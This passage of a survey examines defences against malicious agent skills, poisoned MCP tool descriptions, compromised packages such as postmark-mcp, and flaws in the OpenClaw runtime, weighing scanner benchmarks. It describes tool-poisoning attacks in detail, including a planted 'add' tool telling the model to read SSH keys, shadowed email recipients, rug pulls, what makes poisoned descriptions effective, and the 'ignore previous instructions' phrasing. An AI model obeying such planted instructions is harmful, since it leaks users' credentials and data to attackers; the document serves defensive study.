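Detection results depend heavily on the test set. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) evaluated SkillSpector's rules on skills from sources held back for testing. The rules caught none of the malicious skills and flagged 0.55% of the benign ones, whereas in the test by Yang and colleagues, SkillSpector caught 52.0% and flagged 17.3%. Results for fixed rules can change greatly when attackers or benchmark builders write skills differently.

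SkillSpector also produces inconsistent verdicts when it uses a language model. When Yang and colleagues ran it three times on the same skills with Qwen3.6, its verdict changed at least once for 57% of the skills in one collection of real cases and 42% in another. Its overall accuracy score stayed fairly stable because the changes partly cancelled out. If the version on ClawHub varies this much, some of its disagreement with the other scanners is random.

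### False alarms

NVIDIA reports that SkillSpector's precision is about 87% with the language model turned on. Yang and colleagues found a similar precision of 86% to 94%, but 60% of the skills in their test were malicious. On ClawHub, where 0.3% of skills are malicious, even skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 would have a precision of only about 4%.

Yang and colleagues later collected 84,560 SkillSpector reports from ClawHub, and 45.8% of them recommended against installation. Users who see that warning on nearly half of all skills have little reason to take it seriously.

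Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings from harmless skills that detectors had blocked, to find out why. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to credentials or local data that the skill needed for its work. One skill that makes phone calls triggered a warning because it sent its access key to the phone service that had issued the key. SkillSpector flagged the official installation command for a developer tool because someone might compromise the download site. Other warnings came from matching keywords, such as "system" or "policy", that were used in an unrelated sense.

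Some of these errors are easy to fix. Yang and colleagues added instructions to skill-vetter to address the causes they had found, then tested it on new skills. On one set of 150 benign skills, its false alarms with GPT-5.4 fell from an average of 66 to 9, and it also missed fewer malicious skills. But on a benchmark not used in the error analysis, the improved version with Qwen3.6 still missed about 114 of 154 malicious skills.

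Other scanners have the same problem. *SkillGate* (2026), which introduces a competing detector, tested two of them on 1,500 benign and 150 malicious skill files. ClawVet wrongly flagged 756 of the benign files, and SkillScanner flagged 261 at its best rules-only setting.

In November, a small firm called Workloft ran SkillSpector's rules on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files (Alfred and Bob, 2026, *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*). It ran the scanner without the language model or network access.

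SkillSpector reported 276 high or critical findings. Alfred and Bob read all of them and found none that was malicious. Seven were accurate, including four about older skills that told the agent to read a credentials file directly. The other 269 were false alarms. Some came from skills that quote "ignore previous instructions" to warn the agent about it, and others from the firm's own security checks, which contain the credential patterns they are meant to block. The firm counted separately, and did not review, another 5,174 alerts from a single rule that fired on packages bundled with two plugins.

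They then planted ten malicious skills of their own, and SkillSpector produced a high or critical finding on nine. The tenth contained a JavaScript file that sent the computer's environment variables to a remote server. SkillSpector does not track data through JavaScript, so it rated this only medium. One of the nine was a plain-English request to send out data, which SkillSpector caught only because the request mentioned a .env file. Alfred and Bob expect a reworded version to get past the rules.

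Catching nine of the ten depended on blocking any skill with a high or critical finding. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* similarly recommends blocking a release with such a finding until someone fixes the problem or formally accepts it. SkillSpector's "do not install" threshold would have let four of the ten through. The stricter rule would also block 41 of the firm's 107 harmless items, so Alfred and Bob treat a block as a request for someone to review the skill. That is manageable for a firm that installs a few skills at a time, but at the same rate, a registry the size of ClawHub would have to review about 26,000 skills by hand.

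## Poisoned tool descriptions in MCP servers

In tool poisoning, an attacker puts malicious instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads before any tool runs. Users can read the SKILL.md file of a skill they install, but many agents show them only a shortened version of the tool descriptions that an MCP server sends to the model.

### From the manifest to the model

When an agent connects to its MCP servers, the runtime copies all their manifests into the model's context, the text the model works from. This puts tool descriptions written by strangers alongside those from trusted companies. The model relies on these descriptions to choose tools and use them correctly, so if one includes a rule, such as reading a certain file before any file operation, the model may follow it as part of its task.

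The term "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, April 2025). Its example is a tool named "add" that adds two numbers. The tool's description includes instructions for the model to first read two files from the user's computer and pass their contents to the tool in an extra text field named "sidenote". One file holds the user's MCP settings, which often contain passwords for other servers, and the other holds a private key for logging in to remote machines. The description also includes an instruction to distract the user with a long explanation of how addition works.

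Beurer-Kellner and Fischer tried the tool on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent read both files and sent them to the server. Cursor asked for approval before the call, but its dialog did not show the full input, so the user could not see the key.

The attack can work even if the user never asks for the malicious tool. In another experiment, Cursor had access to a trusted server for sending email and a malicious server with a different version of the "add" tool. The description of "add" contained a false rule that all email had to go to a particular address to avoid a technical problem. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, it used the trusted email tool but sent the message to the attacker.

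Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. Someone who checked only the email server would find nothing wrong, and the session log would show only a call to a trusted tool, with the wrong address among its arguments. A scanner therefore needs to read the descriptions from every connected server.

A server can also send a harmless description until the user approves it, then replace it with a malicious one. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull. Its experiments showed that these attacks can work on one popular program, but not how often they succeed.

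### How often models follow the instructions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested poisoned tool descriptions on 20 model settings in August 2025. The researchers wrote poisoned tools to add to 45 real MCP servers, which had 353 tools of their own. Language models drafted the test cases, and the researchers checked each one by hand. The paper reports 1,348 cases, but its breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497.

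In each test, the model received the server's real tools, one poisoned description and a harmless request. The poisoned tool did not have to run, but the attack succeeded only if the model called a legitimate tool to do the harmful part, such as using the server's file reader to fetch a private key.

The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The rate was 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini, 61.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No model refused more than 3% of the attacks. When an attack failed, the model usually carried out the user's request and ignored the planted instruction.

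The most successful attacks, which worked 46.7% of the time, changed one detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email. Wang and colleagues suggest that these attacks are harder for a model to detect because the model still calls the tool the user wanted.

An effective poisoned description specifies when to act, what to do and a plausible reason for doing it. Wang and colleagues took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that puts them in a tool's output, and moved them into tool descriptions. On one model, Qwen3-8B, these instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the researchers' own attacks. The older instructions named an action but did not specify when to perform it. A defence that works against malicious tool output may therefore need separate testing against malicious descriptions.

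Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their results for the Qwen3 family support this for reasoning, a mode in which the model works through a problem before answering, but less clearly for size:

| Model | Attack success, reasoning off | Attack success, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
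| Qwen3-32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning at least doubled the attack success rate at every model size. The 14B model was less vulnerable than the 8B model, and the largest model was less vulnerable than the 32B model.

One result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that a model can become resistant to a particular phrasing. When the researchers put an "IMPORTANT" tag before the instruction, as in Invariant Labs' example, attacks on most models succeeded slightly more often. On Claude, the success rate fell from 26–48%, depending on the type of attack, to 6–17%. It rose again when they replaced the tag with an order to ignore all previous instructions. Anthropic may have trained the model on the published example, but the experiment did not test this.

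The models in *MCPTox* are all more than a year old, so these rates don't describe current models. The tests also ran without a scanner or a user to approve each call. SkillSafe's *MCP Tool Poisoning* cites a more recent paper, from January 2026, in which automatically generated attacks succeeded up to 84.2% of the time across 12 agents. That figure is a maximum, so comparing it with the 36.5% average doesn't show whether models have become more or less vulnerable.

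### The Cursor flaw CVE-2025-54136

A rug pull works because the user's approval stays in force after the description changes. Cursor had a similar flaw, publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-54136, in how it handled the settings file that lists a project's MCP servers. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) explain in *CVE-2025-54136* how they found it at Check Point Research.

Each entry in the settings file has a name, a command that starts the server, and arguments for that command. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry but tied the approval only to the entry's name. An attacker who could edit a shared project could add an entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command while keeping the name. Cursor would run the new command without asking, and again each time the colleague opened the project. In the researchers' demonstration, the new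 command gave them remote control of the computer.

Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the fix, but the researchers tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now requires new approval.

The official record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), rates the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10. An attacker needs either permission to change the project or a way to write files on the victim's computer. On 4 August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

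Cursor itself ran the command in this attack, which didn't involve a tool description or require the model to do anything. Some accounts confuse the flaw with tool poisoning. Zealynx, for example, describes it as an attack in which malicious text in tool descriptions enters the model's context. Tenable distinguishes this flaw from CVE-2025-54135, another Cursor flaw that different researchers disclosed the same week.

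The difference affects which defence works. Version 1.3 prompts for approval again when the settings file changes, but a remote server can send a new description without changing that file. A scanner that reads only manifests would not detect a new startup command.

### What manifest scanners check

Manifest scanners use up to three kinds of check, each suited to a different problem.

Pattern rules search tool descriptions and input formats for wording typical of known attacks. They are fast and can run without sending the text to an outside service. They are best at finding copies of published attacks.

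A language-model judge is meant to catch reworded attacks. It can flag a tool for adding numbers that requests a private key, even without a rule about keys, because addition doesn't require one. But the judge may be wrong, and the tool's description may contain text meant to mislead it.

The remaining check detects rug pulls. The scanner stores a hash of each description when the user approves it, then compares it with the current description's hash. Invariant Labs recommended this in its original post. Any edit changes the hash, so someone still has to decide whether the new text is harmful. The check doesn't detect descriptions that were malicious from the start or attacks that change only the server's code.

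Two scanners with similar names, mcp-scan and mcp-scanner, do much of the scanning for poisoned tool descriptions. Invariant Labs made mcp-scan, which Snyk now maintains and used in its audit of ClawHub. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, mcp-scan inspects tool descriptions and the agent's settings, and looks for both poisoning and rug pulls. Cisco makes mcp-scanner. According to Cisco's *MCP Scanner*, it has three main engines that can run together or separately: pattern rules, a language-model judge and Cisco's own detection service.

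Getting the manifest can be dangerous. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) points out that mcp-scan has to start a server to scan it, so malicious startup code runs before the scan finishes. Cisco's scanner can read a saved manifest instead, but someone still has to get it, preferably by starting the server in a sandbox.

*When MCP Servers Attack* also tested mcp-scan on 120 malicious servers that the researchers had generated, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. The scanner detected four of the servers, all with poisoned descriptions.

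### The test of Cisco's mcp-scanner

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Cisco's pattern rules on manifests from 1,907 recorded agent sessions in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. The sessions come from ACE, a collection they built to compare different kinds of evidence about attacks. For ACE, they altered copies of 31 real MCP servers to imitate a compromised package.

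They left out 36 sessions, 22 of them because the outcome was ambiguous, and scored the other 1,871. The attack took effect in 731 of these. In the other 1,140, the server was unaltered or the recording showed no effect from the attack.

The scanner flagged 15.9% of the malicious sessions and 16.3% of the others, so flagging sessions at random would have worked about as well. Those rates imply that about 38% of the flagged sessions were malicious, compared with 39% of all the sessions.

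King and colleagues give two reasons for the low recall. The first is that attackers can reword an instruction. Cisco's rule for coercive instructions looked for phrases such as "this tool" and "sidenote required", which closely resemble the wording of the 2025 "add" example. The altered servers used different wording. For example, the rule missed a description that presented reading a private key as a compliance step before every file read.

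A scanner could do well on a test that reuses published attacks and still miss the same attacks when they are reworded. The first attack in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of how MCP clients handle poisoned descriptions, again contains a request for Cursor's settings file and a warning that the tool won't work without it.

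The other reason is that 52 of the 82 malicious server versions changed only the code and left the manifest identical to the original. One kind of attack, for example, read a credentials file while the tool did its normal job. No manifest scanner could have distinguished these 52 versions from the originals. Any flag on one of them must have come from text that was also in the original, so some of the scanner's few detections may have been coincidences.

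The 16.3% false-positive rate is not the rate at which the scanner flags clean servers. The 1,140 sessions without an observed effect include some in which the server was malicious but the agent never used the altered tool. If the scanner correctly flagged a poisoned description in one of these sessions, King and colleagues still counted it as a false alarm.

### Flags on real servers

Cankurt (2026), in *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, ran an earlier version of Cisco's pattern rules on 33 real servers with 433 tools. The rules produced 27 flags on ten of the servers. He reviewed all the flags and considered six to be genuine concerns, which is a precision of about 22% as defined earlier. He also reports a false-positive rate of about 78%, but that figure is the share of flags that were wrong.

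All six were cases of excess access, such as tools that could search the whole disk or run any database command, and none involved a hidden instruction. The count depends on one person's judgement, and Cankurt lists one of the database flags as a false positive in one place and as a genuine concern in another.

Eight of the false alarms came from ordinary documentation. For example, a popular tool for looking up programming references has a note that the model must call one function before another, and Cisco's rule matched the phrase "You MUST call this function". Legitimate and poisoned descriptions both contain instructions for the model, so a rule broad enough to catch reworded attacks would probably also flag more notes like this one.

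Cankurt found no confirmed poisoning, but the sample was only 33 servers. Cankurt cites a 2025 scan of 1,899 servers by Hasan and colleagues that reported tool poisoning in 5.5%. At that rate, about two of the 33 would be poisoned, and pattern rules could have missed them.

He also ran mcp-scan, which reported 33 changes to tool definitions, most of them harmless. Blocking every changed description would often interrupt legitimate work, so a company needs someone to review the changes or a second check to sort them.

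### What the test left out

King and colleagues used only Cisco's offline pattern rules, not the language-model judge, which is the part of the scanner designed for reworded instructions. The judge might have caught many of the poisoned descriptions that the rules missed, but 52 of the manifests were identical to the originals, so it could not have told them apart.

Since the first release, Cisco has added an analyser that reads a server's source code. According to Cisco, it traces how data moves through the program, then a language model compares the code's behaviour with the documentation. This could find a tool that secretly copies credentials, even if its description is unchanged. The analyser needs the source code, which the operator of a remote server may not share. In that case, Cisco recommends the other engines.

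Neither that announcement nor Cisco's launch post for the scanner gives a recall or false-positive rate, and Cisco does not appear to have replied publicly to the test.

*VIPER-MCP* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner with its language-model judge, but on accidental coding flaws that let untrusted input reach a dangerous operation. The scanner missed at least 64% of the vulnerable servers. It also flagged harmless servers because the judge read the descriptions, not the code, and classed legitimate but powerful tools as unsafe. These results don't show how well the judge recognises a poisoned description, and they come from a study that introduces a competing tool. King and colleagues plan to release their sessions, which would let anyone, including Cisco, run the judge on the same manifests.

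## postmark-mcp: a package that changed after it was trusted

In September 2025, a developer added one line of code to postmark-mcp, an npm package that lets agents send email. From then on, it sent a copy of every message to an outside address. The package's tool descriptions apparently stayed the same, so a manifest scanner would have found nothing new.

Postmark is a service that businesses use to send email such as receipts and password resets. It maintains an official MCP server on GitHub. An npm user named phanpak copied that server's code and published it on npm under the same name. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the copy and had never put its own server on npm.

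An official-sounding name on a public registry is weak evidence that a package is official. When *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) came out, PyPI had two unofficial packages named after Slack, which had no official MCP server.

### How Koi found the change

According to Koi, every version up to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added code on line 231 that put the developer's address in the BCC (blind carbon copy) field of each email. This sent the developer a copy without showing the address to the other recipients.

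Koi's automated risk engine flagged a suspicious change in the new version's behaviour, and Koi's researchers then read the code and found the line. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) credits the discovery to Idan Dardikman, Koi's chief technology officer. Koi sells the engine and doesn't explain what triggered the alert, so its claim that no traditional security tool would have flagged the package remains untested.

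The company published its findings on 25 September, eight days after the malicious release. The developer did not answer the company's questions but deleted the package from npm.

Nobody knows how much email leaked. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day by assuming that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and that each of those 300 was a separate organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the download figure was measured, and one organisation can download a package many times.

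The package may also have been much newer than Koi suggests. Koi describes a tool people had come to rely on over months. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, dates the first upload to 15 September, two days before the malicious version. It also puts total downloads at just over 1,600, barely more than Koi's figure for one week, which would fit a package that was online for little more than a week. If those dates are right, a company that refused packages less than a month old would have avoided postmark-mcp without reading any code.

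### Which tools could have caught it

Koi reports that the BCC line was the only change in version 1.0.16. If so, the manifest and its hash stayed the same, and no manifest scanner could have told the two versions apart.

The agent's transcript would have looked normal too. The agent called the email tool with a recipient, a subject and a message, and the tool reported success. The package added the BCC address after it received the call, so a gateway between the agent and the package would have inspected the call without that address in it.

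The email left through Postmark's own service, as it was supposed to, so a network filter that checks only destinations would have allowed it. A system-call monitor would have recorded a connection to the expected service, but encryption would normally have hidden the recipients from it. A sandbox could have revealed the copy only if the trial run sent an email and recorded the full request to Postmark.

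Static analysis does examine the line that adds the BCC address. However, adding a BCC address is an ordinary feature of email software, which some companies use to archive their mail. A rule against fixed addresses in code that sends email might have caught this line, but it would also raise false alarms on legitimate archiving.

Companies often check their packages against lists of known vulnerabilities, but those lists mostly cover accidental flaws in legitimate software. Spectra Assure's *postmark-mcp*, a package report from the security company ReversingLabs, shows no known vulnerabilities but four reports of malware. Other lists cover malicious packages, but only once someone has found them. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the package's entry in a public database that many tools consult, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the release.

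Comparing versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have shown the new line. Someone installing the package for the first time could have compared it with Postmark's official code on GitHub, which should have exposed the same line.

Checking the recipients would have revealed the hidden copy without anyone reading the code. If an agent asks to email one customer and the mail service logs two recipients, something in between added the second. Koi advises users to search their email logs for copies sent to the attacker's domain. A company could also have its mail system reject any recipient the agent did not name. This would block the copy before it was sent, even if the attacker changed addresses.

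### Cloned skills on skills.sh

In July 2026, an attacker used the same approach with skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel. The campaign targeted users of Paperclip and Browser Use, two popular AI tools.

On 2 July, a GitHub account named karli-paperclip copied the whole Paperclip repository into an organisation with a nearly identical name. By 5 July, the copied skills were on skills.sh, still clean and gaining installs. On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide to seven places in the repository, with instructions for agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. On a Mac or Linux computer, the program searched 127 locations for login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent what it found to the attacker.

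The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The harmful command was only in the setup guide, which an agent would open when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Other skills in the set also directed agents to that guide. A scanner that read only SKILL.md would have missed the command, and a trial run might have missed it too if Paperclip was already working on the computer.

Zenity Labs found the campaign by running skills in a sandbox, but a scan that read every file after 11 July would also have had a good chance of finding it. From that date, the setup guide contained a readable command to download, decode and run a program. OpenSourceMalware had considered similar commands in the ClawHavoc skills fairly easy to detect. This case is therefore weak support for the argument in Zenity's (2026) press release for its free sandbox service, that reading files misses skills whose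 harmful behaviour appears only when they run. A scan on 5 July would have correctly passed the skills.

By 2 August, the install counters for these skills added up to more than 1.7 million. The total combines the counters of several skills from one repository, some of them near 300,000, so it isn't the number of users. A person who installed the whole set would count several times. Installing a skill compromised a computer only if the malicious program then ran. Zenity Labs does not know how many people the attacker reached.

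Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report, but copies remained on computers that already had them. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* points out that users have to remove the skills themselves, and Zenity Labs warns that other repositories and catalogues may have copied the instructions. Deleting postmark-mcp from npm likewise left every installed copy running. Stolen keys can still work after the software is removed, so both Koi and Zenity Labs advise replacing any that may have leaked.

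### Pinning and lockfiles

To pin a package, a user specifies the exact version to install instead of accepting the latest. A lockfile also pins all of that package's dependencies, and usually records a hash of each. If someone later changes the contents of a recorded version, the hashes no longer match and the installation stops.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes automatically running the latest version of an MCP server as common practice, and this is how existing postmark-mcp users began leaking email without knowing it. Anyone who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have kept a clean copy. But a new user who installed the package on 18 September and pinned 1.0.16 would have locked in the malicious version. Pinning prevents unnoticed changes but doesn't ensure that the pinned version is safe. It also delays security fixes until someone updates the pin.

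Pinning a package does not prevent every change to the code it runs. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, describes servers that load part of their code from another website each time they run. That code can change while the package and its hash stay the same. A company that connects to a server on someone else's computer has no package to pin.

*MCP-38* also notes that MCP has no built-in way for an agent to check whether a tool's manifest, code or behaviour has changed since the user approved it. As with the Cursor flaw CVE-2025-54136, the user approves a name, and someone else can later change what it refers to. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that in all seven agent frameworks tested, a tool can keep the permissions a user granted it after its code changes.

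### SkillFortify's lockfile for skills

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a tool that creates lockfiles for skills and scans the skills for malicious behaviour.

SkillFortify starts with a dependency graph, which lists the available versions of each skill, the other skills each version depends on, any conflicts between them, and the access each version requires. A solver then looks for a set of versions that meets every dependency, contains no conflicts and stays within the access the user allows. If no such set exists, SkillFortify reports which requirements conflict. If one does, it writes the chosen versions to a file named skill-lock.json, with a SHA-256 hash of each skill's contents. At installation, each skill's contents must match its hash, and a mismatch means that the skill or the lockfile has changed.

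The solver takes about 27 milliseconds for 1,000 skills, which is fast enough for everyday use. A lockfile made on 5 July would have exposed the change to the Paperclip skills if its hashes covered the setup guide as well as SKILL.md.

SkillFortify would probably have been less useful against postmark-mcp, because for MCP servers it reads the settings entry that starts the server, not the server's code. An entry that runs the latest version of postmark-mcp would have looked the same before and after 17 September.

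Bhardwaj tested the scanner on 540 generated skills, half of them malicious. It caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills and wrongly flagged none of the others. That is 92.6% recall and 100% precision, which combine into an F1 score of 96.15%:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Most of SkillFortify's misses were attacks that a skill's own files can't reveal. It caught four of eight skills whose names imitated legitimate ones (typosquatting), the method used for the Paperclip clones. It caught none of the eight that reused the name of a company's internal package (dependency confusion). Detecting either attack reliably requires a list of the legitimate names.

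The perfect precision is weak evidence of how the scanner would perform on real registries. Bhardwaj generated the harmless skills to contain nothing suspicious, and acknowledges that real ones, which often run programs and use the network, would be a harder test. Even for skills like those in the test, zero false alarms on 270 harmless skills is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.4%. On ClawHub's 67,453 skills, of which 206 had a malicious verdict, that rate would produce about 940 false alarms and about 190 correct flags. Bhardwaj did not run any competing scanner on the same skills.

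SkillFortify's mathematical guarantee covers only access. If the tool finds no violation, the operations it extracted from the skill stay within the access the skill declares. The guarantee doesn't cover commands that a skill assembles while running or programs it downloads later, and the Paperclip skills depended on such a download.

The tool also calculates a trust score, which is meant to penalise abandoned skills by halving after about 69 days without an update. However, an update restarts this period, so an attacker who took over a neglected skill could restore its score by releasing a malicious version that the scanner missed.

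### Provenance, release diffs and delays

Signed provenance records where a release came from, such as the source repository and the automated process that published it. It could have shown postmark-mcp users that the package did not come from Postmark's repository. It would not have distinguished version 1.0.16 from the earlier ones, because the same developer published them all.

A verified origin does not guarantee that a package is safe. According to Zenity Labs, the attacker behind the Paperclip skills also published a PyPI package named paperclip-ai, using a login method that lets PyPI confirm which GitHub repository a release came from. The source code in that repository looked harmless, but the publishing process ignored it and uploaded a file the attacker had prepared separately, which contained password-stealing code. The release did come from that repository, but reading the source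 code there would not have revealed what users were installing.

A release diff lists the lines that differ between two versions, so it can show the harmful change. Someone still has to recognise it as harmful. That would have been easy for the single line in postmark-mcp, but a routine update can change thousands of lines.

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, found that half of those with more than one version had changed what they advertise to agents, two in five silently. Another 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Servers with silent changes had three times the odds of a high-severity security finding, though this doesn't show that the changes caused the problems. The study recommends that the registry keep versions of tool definitions and give agents a diff when a definition changes. This would help against rug pulls, but catching the change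 in postmark-mcp would have required a diff of its code.

A company can also wait before adopting new releases, hoping that someone else finds any problems first. The table shows how long it took to find the problems in postmark-mcp and in the skills and packages in the skills.sh campaign.

| Release | Became malicious | Time until someone detected it |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 (npm) | 17 September 2025 | About 8 days, to Koi's report |
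| Paperclip skills (skills.sh) | 11 July 2026 | About 3 weeks |
| browser-use-headless (PyPI) | 13 July 2026 | Under 2 hours |
| paperclip-ai (PyPI) | 20 July 2026 | Within an hour |

A three-day wait would have been long enough for both PyPI packages, but not for postmark-mcp or the skills. Waiting also helps only if the user then checks for warnings or the registry has removed the release. PyPI recorded downloads of both packages until 26 July, days after researchers had reported them. Some malicious skills also stay hidden for longer than most companies would wait. Zenity says another skill was installed more than 250,000 times and went undetected for several months.

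## Security flaws in OpenClaw's own code

Even if every skill, server and package is trustworthy, a mistake in the agent runtime can expose the user's computer to attack. OpenClaw's developers published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. An advisory describes a flaw and usually names the version that fixes it.

Few of these flaws involve tricking the model. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the first 470 advisories by component. The largest group, 121, concerned OpenClaw's gateway, the central program that connects its other parts. (This gateway isn't a security checkpoint of the kind described earlier.) Another 119 were in the code that receives messages from services such as Telegram and Slack, and 77 were in the code that decides which commands may run. Only 11 concerned the text that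 the model reads. Many of the messaging flaws arose because OpenClaw decided whom to trust by identity details that a sender could change.

These counts partly reflect where researchers looked. But *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 180 issues from OpenClaw's code repository and 162 Reddit posts. Access control, exposed data, injection and unsafe execution accounted for most of the weaknesses, although Akhond and colleagues did not check whether an attacker could exploit them.

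### CVE-2026-25253

Users can manage the OpenClaw agent from a control page in their browser. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026), the page took the gateway's address from the link that opened it and connected without checking the address or asking the user. It also sent the user's access token, which the gateway accepts as proof of identity. A malicious link could therefore deliver the token to an attacker.

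The attacker could use the token to change the agent's settings, including its sandbox and tool restrictions, and run code on the victim's computer. Setting the gateway to accept connections only from the same computer didn't prevent this, because the victim's browser made the outgoing connection.

The fix makes the page ask the user to confirm a new gateway address. *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that OpenClaw released the fix on 30 January in version 2026.1.29, and gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10.

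CVE-2026-25253 was a flaw in OpenClaw's own code, so a scanner for skills or manifests would have missed it. The security company depthfirst says in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* that its code scanner flagged the flaw by detecting that several operations, each safe alone, were dangerous together.

Once an advisory is public, users can turn to a dependency scanner, a simpler tool that compares installed versions with lists of known flaws. GCVE lists the flaw under clawdbot, the project's earlier name, while Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package, versions <2026.1.29-beta.1* (2026) lists it under openclaw, so a scanner that uses only one of these records could miss a copy installed under the other name. IBM also warns that OpenClaw's flaws are appearing faster than they receive CVE numbers, the standard identifiers that many security products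 use to look up flaws.

OpenClaw also mishandled gateway addresses from other sources. In February, GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) described a flaw in which OpenClaw didn't sufficiently restrict addresses supplied through a tool. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) described another, in which OpenClaw would send the gateway's credentials to an address on the same computer if the model supplied it. Code scanners built for websites normally treat data from a link as untrusted, but they aren't designed to treat values from a language model that way.

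### A benchmark from past advisories

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used OpenClaw's advisories to measure how many runtime flaws code scanners find. For each advisory, they looked for the change that fixed the flaw and downloaded the affected files from just before that change. Of the 602 advisories, they dropped 130 whose fix they couldn't find and 26 that involved no JavaScript or TypeScript, which left 446.

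They then divided the advisories by date. They used the 229 published before 1 April to write new detection rules, and held out the 217 later ones for a single final test of whether the rules also find flaws that their writers had not seen.

The paper is inconsistent about how many advisories the researchers matched to fixes. The main text implies 472, but an appendix reports only 365 with a usable link to a fix. The researchers say they are releasing the list of advisories and fixes, which would let others check it.

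Two general tools were tested on the 217 held-out advisories. Semgrep Pro, with about 2,815 rules, mainly matches patterns in code. CodeQL, with 104 security queries, turns a program into a database and can also follow data through it. Semgrep Pro found 47 of the flaws (21.7%) and CodeQL found 30 (13.8%). Together they found 68 (31.3%), with only nine found by both.

These counts are generous because a tool received credit for any finding in any file that the fix changed, even if the finding had nothing to do with the flaw. But the test also put CodeQL at a disadvantage by running it on only those files, so it couldn't follow data that passed through the rest of OpenClaw. Scanning the full program isn't an easy solution, since 21 of the 104 queries failed to finish within four hours when the researchers tried it.

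### Why general rules miss most of the flaws

A scanner that traces data through a program needs to know where untrusted data enters and which operations are dangerous if that data reaches them. General rules for JavaScript are mostly written for websites, where the untrusted data comes from a visitor's request and the dangerous operations include database queries and shell commands.

An agent also receives untrusted data from the model's output, tool results, files in the workspace and its own stored memory. Unless a rule lists these sources as untrusted, the scanner can trace a value from the model to a shell command without reporting a problem. Agents also have additional dangerous operations, such as writing text into a prompt or saving it to memory.

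CVE-2026-27001 is unusual in both its source, a folder name, and its dangerous operation, passing text to the model as part of its instructions. OpenClaw puts the path of its working folder into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any request. OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026) explains that versions before 2026.2.15 did this without cleaning the path. Folder names can contain line breaks and invisible characters, so an attacker who controlled the name could make part of it look like a separate instruction. The model might then misuse a tool or reveal private data.

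A rule for websites would miss this flaw because it involves a folder name and a prompt rather than a visitor's request and a database query. Zhang and colleagues wrote a rule that treats folder names as potentially hostile and prompts as needing protection. It flags text built from a variable with a name such as workspaceDir, cwd or projectRoot, unless the code passes that text through a recognised sanitising function.

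However, the rule matches names and does not trace where the data goes. As printed in the paper, one of its patterns matches any text built from such a variable, including an error message that never reaches the model. The rule also recognises only two cleaning functions, sanitizePromptText and stripControlChars. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw with a different one, sanitizeForPromptLiteral, according to Miggo's *CVE-2026-27001*, so the rule might still flag the repaired line, depending on how they wrote it.

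### CLAWAUDIT's results

This rule is part of CLAWAUDIT, a set of 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 queries for CodeQL that Zhang and colleagues wrote from the earlier advisories. Adding them to the general rules greatly increased the number of advisories detected:

| Rules | 229 advisories used to write the rules | 217 held-out advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Pro | 58 (25.3%) | 47 (21.7%) |
| CodeQL | 28 (12.2%) | 30 (13.8%) |
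| Semgrep Pro with CLAWAUDIT | 150 (65.5%) | 145 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL with CLAWAUDIT | 181 (79.0%) | 163 (75.1%) |

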